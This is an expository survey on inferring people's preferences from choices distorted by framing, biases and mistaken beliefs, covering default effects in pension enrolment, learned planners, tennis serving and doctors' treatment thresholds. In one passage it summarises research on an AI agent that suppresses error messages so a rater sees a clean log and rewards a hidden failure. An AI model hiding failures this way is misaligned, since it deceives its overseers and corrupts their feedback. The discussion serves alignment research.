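Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that people have a true preference between two options and ask what an observer can learn about it when each person chooses only once, under a single frame. Suppose a company gives each new employee one of two forms, one with option A as the default and the other with option B. When A is the default, 80% choose A, and when B is the default, 50% choose A. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions.

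*Frame separability* means that the default doesn't affect which option an employee prefers. This assumption is the exclusion restriction, and without it both percentages could reflect true preferences. Changing the default can take effort, as long as that effort doesn't alter which option the employee would rather end up with.

*Frame exogeneity* means that the form an employee receives is unrelated to how they would choose. Random assignment guarantees this. The observer can then attribute the 30-percentage-point gap to the forms rather than to differences between the people who received them.

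*Frame monotonicity* means that making an option the default never leads anyone to switch away from it. The 50% of employees who pick A when B is the default would also pick A if A were the default, so they always choose A. By the same reasoning, 20% always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the default. The observer learns the size of each group, but not which group a person who accepted the default belongs to.

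The *consistency principle* is the normative assumption that people who choose the same option under both frames prefer that option. It connects behaviour to preferences, and here it rules out the possibility that employees reliably pick the option they like less. 70% of the employees choose consistently and 50% choose A under both frames, so under this assumption 50/70, or about 71%, of the consistent employees prefer A.

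None of the four assumptions reveals what the default-followers prefer. If a share p of them prefer A, the share of all employees who prefer A is

0.5 + 0.3p

This is 50% if none of them prefer A and 80% if all of them do.

Without monotonicity, some employees might always reject the default and choose the other option. The observer would mistake half of these contrarians for people who always choose A and half for people who always choose B. At most 20% of employees can be contrarians, because only 20% choose B when A is the default.

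| Contrarians | Always choose A | Always choose B | Follow the default | Consistent employees who prefer A | All employees who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 71% | 50–80% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 40–90% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 30–100% |

At least half of employees choose A whichever option is the default, but an observer who can't rule out contrarians (people who choose against the default) can conclude only that at least 30% prefer A.

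The consistency principle fails if a bias affects choices under both frames. A present-biased employee might take a smaller payment now over a larger one next year, whichever option is the default, and the method would record this as a true preference. Goldin and Reck say their approach corrects only for frames that vary in the observer's data. To detect present bias, the observer would also need to see choices that people make well in advance.

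### Learning about the people who follow the default

The simplest approach is to assume that default-followers have the same preferences as everyone else, which would mean that 71% of all employees prefer A. But people may follow a default because they have little to gain by changing it. If employees who prefer A tend to care a great deal, and those who prefer B only slightly, most default-followers will prefer B. The assumption is more plausible when the observer compares people of similar age, income and background.

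Another approach is to change how strongly the default affects people. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this without changing preferences a *decision quality instrument*. In the example, suppose the company gives some randomly chosen employees more time to decide. Among them, 74% choose A when it is the default and 56% when B is. The share who always choose A rises from 50% to 56%, and the share who always choose B from 20% to 26%. Extra time makes another 12% of employees consistent, and half of those prefer A, compared with 71% of the original consistent group. The possible range for the share of all employees who prefer A narrows to 56–74%.

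This relies on a further exclusion restriction, that giving employees more time doesn't change what they prefer. It also provides no direct evidence of what the 18% who still follow the default prefer.

### Enrolling in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health-care and insurance firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one.

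With all four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The conclusion about the whole workforce depends on what else the observer assumes:

| Assumptions | Default-followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The first two and the consistency principle, without monotonicity | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
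| All four, and consistent people are at least as likely to prefer enrolment | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and consistency is unrelated to preference among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and similar people follow the default only when they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The data give some support to the third row, because groups in which more employees were consistent also had more who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment.

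Goldin and Reck also found some evidence for the other assumptions. Employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics, which supports exogeneity. Automatic enrolment raised participation in every group they examined. A fall in any group would have contradicted monotonicity, but a rise doesn't rule out contrarians at the firm.

The consistency principle is harder to check. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent ones seemed to prefer not to enrol. They might be present-biased under either default, or they might expect to leave within two years, before they would be entitled to keep the employer's contributions. Groups whose members stayed longer showed a much stronger preference for enrolment, which fits the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first, since people who leave jobs early may also be more present-biased.

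A firm choosing between the two policies mainly needs to know what the 36.8% who follow the default prefer, because only their enrolment changes. In the last two rows of the table, most of them prefer to enrol, so automatic enrolment gives more people the option they want. Under the four assumptions alone, all of them could prefer not to enrol. Even an exact percentage would not show how much each person gains or loses. To measure that, the observer would need to see how choices respond to prices.

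### When choices can reveal the best frame

Benkert and Netzer study an adviser who wants to choose the frame that leads a single person to the best decisions. The adviser already knows how each frame distorts choices, which means the planner is known and takes the frame as an extra input. Whether the adviser can identify the best frame from the person's choices depends on the kind of mistake the person makes.

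A shopper ranks four products c, a, b, d, from best to worst. An adviser sees what the shopper would buy from every possible selection of these products. In one version, the shopper is a *satisficer*, who is happy with either of their two favourites and takes whichever is listed first. If neither is in stock, they choose the better of the others. When the shop lists products alphabetically, the shopper buys a whenever it is available, exactly as if they preferred a to c. When the shop lists c before a, they buy c whenever it is available. If both favourites are in stock, the listing order alone determines which one they choose, so no amount of data can show the adviser which one they like more.

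In another version, a search engine shows two products on its first page and two on its second. The shopper picks the better available product on the first page, and looks at the second page only if everything on the first is out of stock. This shopper makes mistakes too, but two frames are enough to find the best first page:

| First page | The shopper behaves as if their ranking were | What the adviser learns |
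|---|---|---|
| a and b | a, b, c, d | a is better than b, and c is better than d |
| a and d | a, d, c, b | a is better than d, and c is better than b |

Both a and c are better than both b and d, so the best first page shows a and c. The adviser still doesn't know how the shopper ranks a against c, or b against d. Four rankings remain possible, but the best first page is the same for all of them.

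Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data can reveal the best frame if and only if all of the person's choices under every frame would identify their true ranking. They assume that every ranking has at least one frame that doesn't distort it. As the search example shows, the adviser may be able to stop before learning the whole ranking.

Goldin and Reck also describe a condition under which the adviser can't rule out any frame as the one that produces no mistakes. In models with the *frame-cancellation property*, a new frame removes all effects of the old one. If the ranking a person seems to have under one frame were their true ranking, they would make the same choices under every other frame as they actually do. Satisficers have this property, and so do people who always take the default, whose preferences Goldin and Reck can estimate only by using information about other people.

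Even when the best frame is identifiable, finding it may take too many observations. The search-engine problem never needs more than three frames, however many products there are, but in the worst models, m options require m! − 1 frames, which is 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten.

All of this assumes the adviser knows the form of the planner. Suppose a person chooses A under one frame and B under another. In one model, the person chooses what they prefer under the first frame and the opposite under the second. In a rival model, the frames have the reverse effects. An adviser who knew which model was right could infer the person's preference, but one who doesn't know can't tell whether the person prefers A or B, which is the same ambiguity as with the sign-flipped twin. Benkert and Netzer suggest using evidence such as eye-tracking or browsing records to find out how people actually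 decide. Netzer told the University of Zurich that scientists cannot yet settle whether nudging, the use of frames to improve people's choices, makes sense.

### Deciding which features are irrelevant

An observer has to decide what counts as a frame, and can't tell from the choices alone whether that decision was right. Suppose 80% of people choose hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and 50% do in summer, the same percentages as in the example with the two forms. An observer who treated the season as a frame would wrongly conclude that 30% of people have no consistent taste and choose according to the season, when in fact hot chocolate is worth more to them on a cold day.

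Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the option from the frame by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so its colour is part of the option. Whether you decided today or last week no longer applies if someone else decides for you, so the timing of the decision is part of the frame. This test is useful, but it would also count the satisfaction of choosing for yourself as part of the frame, even though some people value that satisfaction.

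Their second defence is that their method works however the observer classifies features as relevant or irrelevant. If two economists reach different conclusions because they classify a feature differently, the method shows exactly where they disagree. That makes the disagreement easier to discuss, but a machine acting on one of the classifications could still be wrong.

Outside evidence can sometimes help show whether a feature is irrelevant. A default pension plan might not be a frame if employees take it as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck cite evidence against this from the firm they studied. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled might have moved their contributions towards their colleagues' default rate of 3% if they had seen it as a recommendation, but they did not. This objection is therefore less likely to be correct, but others remain, such as that employees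 value the pension differently for some other reason.

### Separating an AI agent's aims from its user's

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) uses similar reasoning to study an AI agent that makes choices for a person. The feature that varies is the menu of options. Adding an option may change what the agent chooses, but Suleymanov assumes it doesn't change how much the agent or its user values the other options.

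With probability α, the agent chooses according to its user's utility function u, and otherwise according to its own utility function v. In both cases, it picks each option with probability proportional to that option's utility. This is the softmax planner with the exponential already included in u and v. Suleymanov calls α the agent's *compliance*, and the similarity between u and v its *alignment*.

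If the agent followed only one utility function, the ratio between its probabilities of choosing x and y would be the same whatever else was on the menu. A mixture of two different utility functions breaks this rule on at least some menus, and the observer can use the change to separate them. In Suleymanov's example, the observer sees the choices of both the user and the agent:

| Menu | User's choices | Agent's choices |
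|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | x 1/2, y 1/3, z 1/6 | x 1/3, y 1/3, z 1/3 |
| x and y | x 3/5, y 2/5 | x 7/15, y 8/15 |

The agent chooses x and y equally often from the longer menu, but not from the shorter one. To find α, subtract α times the user's probabilities from the agent's. What remains comes from the agent's own utility function, so the ratio of x to y must be the same on both menus:

(1/3 − α/2)/(1/3 − α/3) = (7/15 − 3α/5)/(8/15 − 2α/5)

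The only solution is α = 1/2. The remaining probabilities then give the agent utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for x, y and z, the reverse of its user's ranking. Other menus provide a check, because every menu that reveals α must give the same value.

An observer who sees only the agent's choices can usually recover both utility functions if there are at least four options, but needs further information to tell which one belongs to the user. This is because an agent that follows its user 70% of the time behaves exactly like one that follows its user 30% of the time with the two utility functions swapped. The observer can still measure how much the agent and its user disagree without that information.

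Even knowing the user's choices doesn't help identify what the agent wants if the agent always chooses with the same probabilities as its user. The agent may want the same things as the user, or it may want something else and comply perfectly. Suleymanov notes that a small fall in compliance would do little harm in the first case but could do a lot in the second.

The method also requires α to be the same for every menu and assumes that the user's choices accurately reflect what they want. If the user tends to take whatever is listed first, that habit will either violate the model or become part of u. An agent could then have a compliance of 1 while repeating all of its user's mistakes.

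## Learning the bias from tasks with known goals and from reported beliefs

From an exclusion restriction, the observer learns that two situations are equally good for a person, but not how good they are. In some tasks, the observer may know the reward function itself. For example, a chess player wants to win, and a subject in an experiment may earn money for every point. The observer can then learn something about the planner from the person's behaviour in that task, and use it to infer unknown rewards elsewhere.

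Suppose the person from the A/B example first plays a game in which they choose between 1 point now and 2 points later, and the observer knows they care only about points. They take the single point 62% of the time, so the log-odds of that choice are 0.5. Setting 1 − 2d = 0.5 gives d = 0.25. If the person gives later payoffs the same weight in the original choice, then u = 1 + 2d = 1.5 and B is the better option.

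### Running a learned planner backwards

This calculation assumes that impatience is the only bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data without a prior list of biases. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes softmax noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

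Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. The sign-flipped twin also meets this condition, so they need a further assumption. They test two alternatives, either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward function in some of the tasks.

Both methods represent the planner as a neural network that takes in a map of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate the standard step-by-step calculation of how valuable each state is. The network is *differentiable*, so a computer can calculate how a small change to the network or the reward function would alter the policy. The computer can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's, or hold the network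 fixed and adjust the rewards to infer them from the demonstrator's policy.

For the method with known rewards, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies and their reward functions. They then kept the network fixed and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. For the method without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate 7,000 policies of a simulated optimal agent. They used this network to make initial guesses at the rewards behind 8,000 biased policies, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit those policies more closely. This method uses the assumption that demonstrators are near-optimal only to set the initial network and rewards.

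### Results in simulated grid worlds

Shah and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that gave rewards or penalties. Each move had some chance of taking the demonstrator sideways instead of in the intended direction.

Two demonstrators were present-biased. The naive one set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one exaggerated the chance of the most likely outcome and took risky shortcuts past penalties. An underconfident one took long detours around them. The sixth was optimal, and each of the six also had a version with softmax noise.

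To score a method, Shah and colleagues let a perfect planner pursue the inferred reward function and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results separately for demonstrators with and without noise gives:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
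| Network trained on a softmax agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts optimal and adjusts | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation of rational planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Over all twelve demonstrators, both learning methods did better than a network with a fixed assumption. Much of the advantage came from not having to know beforehand whether the demonstrator was noisy. For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner was hardly better than assuming they were optimal.

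The last row shows how much performance drops with a neural network. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is also true for the biased demonstrators without noise, where an exact planner that wrongly assumed rationality scored about nine points higher than a learned one. But for most of the noisy demonstrators, their conclusion doesn't hold. With a softmax demonstrator who had no other bias, the exact planner scored only 8.7%, against 91% for both learning methods.

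A machine can also score well in such a grid despite misjudging many of the rewards, because it only has to find the best square and stay there.

When the observer knew none of the rewards, the method depended on starting from an optimal planner. When joint training started from an untrained network instead, the learned reward function yielded only 2.6% of the maximum. Choosing the model with the best predictions would have meant choosing this poor reward function. With an optimal demonstrator and rearranged walls, the network that started out untrained predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the network that started out optimal.

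The networks were small and dated from 2019, so their planning errors are weak evidence of what current networks could achieve. Shah and colleagues expected better differentiable planners to make the approach practical. But even with a perfect planning network, an observer would need known rewards or a near-optimal demonstrator to exclude the twin. The study also involved no real people, whose biases may change from task to task.

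### When a learned bias carries over

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks. They find it reasonable for variations of one task, but expect biases to differ between tasks because people use rules of thumb suited to particular domains. A physician, for example, may have a practised routine for chest pain and none for a rare fever. This dependence on context also affected which biases Shah and colleagues simulated. People tend to judge events as more likely if they are recent or easy to recall, but they found no obvious equivalent in a grid because these habits depend so much on context. They used the overconfident and underconfident demonstrators instead.

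The weight measured in the game with points has to apply to the choice between A and B as well. The observer found that d = 0.25 in the game and concluded that B was better. Suppose B is a health benefit, and the person gives later health a weight of 0.75 although they give later points only 0.25. Then u = 2.5 and A is better, so advice based on the game would leave the person worse off by 0.5 each time.

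The amount of noise must also be the same in both tasks. If d is 0.25 in both but the person chooses more carelessly in the second, with σ = 2, the same log-odds of 1 imply that u − 2d = 2, so A is again worth 2.5.

The observer must also be right about the known reward. Perhaps the person finds the game dull, and taking the point now lets them leave early, which is worth 0.5 to them. An observer who doesn't know this mistakes some of the person's boredom for impatience. The correct equation is 1.5 − 2d = 0.5, so d is 0.5 and the two original options are equally good.

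Finally, the task with the known goal has to involve the bias. A game without delayed payoffs would reveal nothing about d, no matter how often the person played it.

An observer who knows the rewards in several tasks can learn a planner from all but one of them and check whether it predicts behaviour in the remaining task. If it does, that is evidence that the planner will also work in similar tasks. But the tasks with well-known rewards are mostly games and experiments, and people mostly want help with other things.

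### Wrong beliefs can look like different preferences

A mistake is more likely to carry over from one task to another if its cause is present in both, such as a false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will avoid it on the way to work and on the way to a restaurant. But beliefs about consequences are as hidden as rewards, and different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior.

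In the A/B example, d could just as well be the probability that the person assigns to receiving B's payoff. The same choices then fit both a person who is certain of receiving the payoff and values A at 3, and a person who gives it a 25% chance and values A at 1.5. If the payoff always arrives, the second person would do better to choose B.

Economists usually settle this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the actual probabilities. The observer can estimate those probabilities by counting how often each outcome followed each action. In the example, the observer would see B's payoff arrive every time and conclude that d = 1 and that both people value A at 3. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption and say it also underlies *model-free* IRL methods, which learn from recorded transitions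 without estimating their probabilities.

Dropping the assumption adds many unknowns. In the earlier example with 10 patient conditions and 4 treatments, the physician has beliefs about next week's condition for each of the 40 combinations of condition and treatment. Describing each set of beliefs takes nine independent probabilities, which adds 360 unknowns to the 40 rewards.

In *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2018) review the reasons for and against assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski argued in 1993 that one generation could learn correct beliefs from an earlier one, but not if conditions had changed or if it could see only part of what had happened. Surveys have since found large errors. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle compared people's beliefs about their own survival with official mortality statistics and concluded that the errors led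 young people to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings 15% too slowly. An economist who assumed correct beliefs might attribute the young people's low saving to impatience.

### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so an observer can treat their reward as known and infer their beliefs instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) gives the server a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. To choose well, the server needs to know how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely they are to win the rally if it does. Both probabilities can depend on the score and on where the previous serves went.

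Anderson and colleagues estimated the actual probabilities from match records and calculated the best strategy against each opponent. Rafael Nadal won about 71% of service games against Novak Djokovic. By their estimate, better choices of direction would have raised this to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt. Gains this large are possible because small advantages accumulate over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games.

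The researchers then asked which beliefs would make the actual serves close to the best choice. The answer depends on how far ahead the server plans, so they compared servers who try to win the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Among ten pairings of top players, planning for the point fitted best in four, planning for the serve in three and planning for the whole game in one. In the other two, a statistical description of the serves fitted better than all three.

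If players planned for the whole game, they would usually have to be far too pessimistic to serve as they did. The beliefs that would explain Nadal's serves to Roger Federer under this assumption predict that Nadal would win 64% of service games, but he actually won 79%. If Nadal planned only for the current point, the beliefs that would explain his serves predict 81%.

Planning one point at a time was nearly optimal given the beliefs inferred for players who plan that way. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the poor serving mainly to wrong beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, not to an inability to optimize. Rawat and Rust also mention laboratory experiments, published in 2025, in which Mu and colleagues traced poor decisions to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in light of new evidence.

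The tennis result depends on assumed formulas for the probabilities as well as a known reward. Anderson and colleagues used formulas with 32 parameters because the match records contain too few serves to estimate the probabilities separately for all 324 combinations of score and recent serves. The assumed reward could also be slightly wrong. If a player avoids tiring serves to save energy for the next set, this method would make the player appear to underestimate how well those serves work.

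Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the same idea to people who control a device. Someone who flies a drone as if it had no momentum will overshoot the target, and a naive observer might infer that they wanted to land further away. The method treats such actions as nearly optimal for the device the person imagines. It uses tasks with known goals to infer how the person thinks the device responds. A machine can then work out where the person was trying to go and choose an action that will get them there. Reddy and colleagues tested the method in simulations and with 12 people.

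Beliefs about a device are good candidates for transfer because they should stay the same when the person's goal changes, although they will eventually change as the person learns from practice.

### Asking people what they expect

An observer can also ask people about their beliefs. In 2004, Manski urged economists to measure expectations as probabilities and use them in models of choice. If the person in the A/B example reports a 25% chance that B's payoff will arrive, the observer can set d = 0.25 and infer that u = 1.5, without knowing any reward in advance.

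An and colleagues list several studies of this kind, including some that use students' expectations to study their choice of courses and smokers' expectations of how long they will live to study why they smoke. According to the thesis *Expectation, Anticipation, and Identification*, economists have increasingly collected such data over the past three decades, and can use them both to check assumptions and to relax them. For example, a survey that finds large errors is direct evidence against rational expectations.

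The method requires people to act on the beliefs they report. If the person says 25% but chooses as if the chance were 75%, A is really worth 2.5 and the observer will recommend the wrong option. Surveys also have to cover what people believed would happen if they took the actions they didn't choose, since those beliefs affect their choices too. For many historical data sets, it is too late to survey the people involved.

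Inference from reported beliefs still requires a stable planner. Bonhomme and Denis (2024) combine people's decisions with their stated beliefs to estimate how they would respond to a change in circumstances, including how the change would affect their beliefs. The estimate is valid only if people keep turning their beliefs into decisions in the same way.

People who rate AI systems also have beliefs about what the systems did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues study raters who see only part of an AI's behaviour. For example, an AI agent might install software and show the rater a log. A log with no errors may mean that the installation worked, or that the agent suppressed the error messages. A developer who assumes the ratings reflect what actually happened will reward logs with no errors, including those that hide a failure.

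The developer can correct for this if they know what the rater believes. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, the rater values a log with an error at −10 and a clean log at 8, and believes that 90% of clean logs mean success. If a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, success must be worth 10, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The developer can then train the agent on what happened instead of what the log showed.

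Lang and colleagues prove that feedback from raters with known beliefs sometimes determines the value of every outcome up to a constant, but that ambiguity remains in other realistic cases. In this example, the answer depends on assuming that hidden and visible failures are equally bad. Without that assumption, the rating of clean logs gives only one equation for two unknowns, the values of success and hidden failure.

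### Inferring beliefs and rewards from the same choices

An and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes recover both beliefs and rewards from choices alone. Their main method uses the choices people make as they approach a known deadline. They assume that the reward function and the beliefs stay the same over time, and that the observer knows the discount factor and the form of the noise. Under these assumptions, the observer can infer what people expect their actions to lead to from how their behaviour changes near the deadline. Such changes can also help to identify rewards and present bias.

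A variant of the bus depot shows how this works. Replacing an engine has a reward of 0, and the manager knows that it always leads to a good engine next month. If the manager runs a bus with a good engine, the engine may wear out. The discount factor is 0.9 and σ = 1. In the last month before the depot closes, the manager runs 88% of buses with good engines and 50% of those with worn ones.

Beliefs can't affect these last choices, so the log-odds give the rewards directly. Running a bus is worth 2 with a good engine and 0 with a worn one. Entering the last month with a good engine is worth log(1 + e²) = 2.13, and entering it with a worn one is worth log 2 = 0.69, a difference of 1.43.

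One month earlier, the log-odds of running a bus with a good engine are

2 − 0.9 × 1.43 × (the believed chance that the engine will wear out)

The manager runs 79% of these buses, so the log-odds of running one are about 1.35, which implies that the manager believes an engine has a 50% chance of wearing out in a month. If the depot's records show that only 20% of engines wear out in a month, the manager is too pessimistic. With correct beliefs, the manager would have run 85% of the buses.

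The observer relies on the reward staying the same in both months. If running a bus with a good engine had been worth 1.61 in the earlier month and 2 in the last, perhaps because demand rose, a manager with correct beliefs would have made the same choices.

If the observer doesn't see the last period, they can't recover the rewards this way. An and colleagues instead eliminate the rewards by taking the change in log-odds from one period to the next. A constant reward cancels out, leaving terms that depend on beliefs and on the changing value of future states. With J possible states, their main theorem requires 2J consecutive periods, and the observer must already know people's beliefs about one action in one state. If the observer knows their beliefs about one action in every state, J + 1 periods are enough. In both cases, people's beliefs about two actions must differ enough for the equations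 to have a unique solution. Recovering the rewards also requires an anchor action.

When decisions continue indefinitely, behaviour no longer changes with time, so the observer needs another source of variation. An and colleagues use a second state variable that people have correct beliefs about, such as a feature of the wider economy. This variable must evolve independently of the first and affect the reward linearly.

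In simulations, wrongly assuming that people's beliefs were correct produced errors of 22% to 40% in the estimated rewards, and the errors persisted as the sample grew from 300 people to 2,500. An and colleagues also applied their method to American women aged 39 to 60 who were deciding whether to work. The women seemed to overestimate the chance that a low household income would rise and the chance that a high one would fall. The model predicts that, with correct beliefs, women with low and medium incomes would work more and those with high incomes would work less.

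If the reward for working changes as women approach 60, the method may attribute the resulting change in behaviour to their beliefs about income. Assuming constant beliefs also rules out learning, even though people have two decades in which to learn.

An exclusion restriction can replace some of these assumptions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that, with such a restriction, an observer who knows a firm's beliefs at two values of the excluded variable can recover both its beliefs and its payoffs, even if the firm misjudges its competitors. Researchers who applied this approach to Burger King found significant evidence of biased beliefs. When they assumed correct beliefs instead, competition seemed to affect the company's profits much less.

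More recent work also considers why people are poorly informed. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) extends earlier identification results to people for whom attention takes effort and who decide how much to learn before choosing. An uninformed choice may then be a sensible response to the effort of learning more. To correct such a choice, an observer would need to separate the effort of attention from both the reward and the person's initial beliefs.

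### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Uncertainty makes people's preferences easier to infer when their beliefs are accurate, but harder when those beliefs are wrong. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a patient who isn't having one, 1 − c for failing to treat a patient who is, and zero for a correct decision.

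If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating them has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treatment is therefore better whenever q is greater than c. If a doctor treats everyone with a risk above 20% and nobody below it, c must be 0.2, which means the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Suppose instead that every patient clearly is or clearly isn't having a heart attack. All doctors with c between 0 and 1 would then make the same decisions, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data could reveal c. The observer needs to see patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 370 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many patients have risks near the threshold, the observer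 needs ten times as many decisions.

As with the earlier gambles between A and C, the point where the doctor switches actions shows how much worse one error is than the other, even if the doctor always makes the best choice.

Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to doctors who don't use all the available information. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.2 looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If a patient's risk is 60% according to the full medical record but only 10% according to those two measurements, the doctor sends them home. An observer who assumed the doctor used the full record would conclude that c was above 0.6. If the observer knows what the doctor looked at, they can recalculate each patient's risk from the same measurements and find the threshold as before. This takes no more data, provided that a doctor with a higher c would never treat someone whom a doctor with a lower c would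 send home.

If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor used, the decisions can still reveal c, but halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The observer also needs a list of the ways the doctor might be restricted, such as every combination of measurements. A technical condition must also limit how much the mismatch between the doctor's decisions and a rival explanation can grow as c changes. Without such a condition, c may remain unidentified.

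In all these cases, the doctor makes the best use of the information they consider. A doctor who instead doubled every risk would start treating patients at a true risk of 10%, and the observer would infer that c was 0.1 when it was 0.2. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimize their expected loss, and they leave other theories of how people handle risk to later work.

Assuming that the doctor is close to optimal does not identify the reward function. If risks are spread evenly, using a threshold t instead of the optimal c adds (t − c)²/2 to the average loss per patient. Suppose the observer knows only that the doctor's average loss is within 0.005 of the minimum. Then, however much data the observer has, an observed threshold of 0.2 fits any c from 0.1 to 0.3, so the doctor might consider a missed heart attack anywhere from 2.3 to 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

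## Bounding the reward when assumptions are weak

An observer who knows only a range for the reward can still make many decisions correctly. If the emergency doctor has a treatment threshold of 20% and an average loss within 0.005 of the minimum, the loss c that the doctor assigns to an unnecessary treatment could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. For any c in that range, a machine acting for this doctor should treat a patient whose risk is 50% and send home one whose risk is 5%. The right decision is in doubt only for patients with risks between 10% and 30%.

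In partial identification, the observer makes only the assumptions they can defend, works out every reward function that fits both those assumptions and the data, and reports the whole set. The example with two defaults used this approach to bound the share of employees who prefer option A between 50% and 80%.

Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. This is the reason to accept a range instead of assuming enough to get one answer. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) criticizes economists for commonly reporting exact estimates and predictions that their evidence can't support, and finds that this practice has merit in a few limited contexts at most. Reporting a range also lets readers add an assumption and see how much it narrows the range.

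### Settling a decision without settling the reward

In the A/B example, the person's choices implied that u = 1 + 2d. B is worth 2 if later payoffs deserve full weight, so the advantage of A is 2d − 1. Different assumptions about d then give different ranges:

| Assumed range of d | Worth of A | Advantage of A over B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | Open |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.8 to 2.8 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Open |
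| 0.6 to 1 | 2.2 to 3 | 0.2 to 1 | A |

The last range is only slightly narrower than the one above it, but it settles the decision because it excludes d = 0.5, where the two options are equally good. An observer can therefore identify the decision without identifying the reward. An observer who only needs to give advice should look for evidence about whether d is above or below 0.5, even if that evidence does little to narrow down d's exact value.

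### Rewards that make the demonstrator nearly optimal

This calculation still assumes softmax noise and a single bias. A weaker assumption is that the demonstrator's regret is at most some number ε, whatever causes their mistakes.

Suppose the person in the A/B example loses at most ε = 0.2 per choice on average, compared with always picking the better option. If A is better by x, they lose x on the 27% of occasions when they choose B, so x is at most 0.2/0.27, or 0.74. If B is better by x, they lose x on the other 73%, so x is at most 0.27. A's advantage over B therefore lies between −0.27 and 0.74, and doubling ε would double both limits.

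Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this idea to sequences of choices. Let f(s, a) be the share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s, with later periods counting less. Their average reward is the sum of f(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. A reward function r belongs to the set if there is a number v(s) for each state that satisfies

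v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + δE[v(s′)] for every state and action

(1 − δ)E[v(s₀)] − Σ f(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ε

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as the total reward any plan could earn from state s. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the total from the starting state s₀ into an average, so the second condition limits the demonstrator's regret to ε. Because both conditions are linear in r and v, linear programming can quickly find the lowest and highest possible value of any reward.

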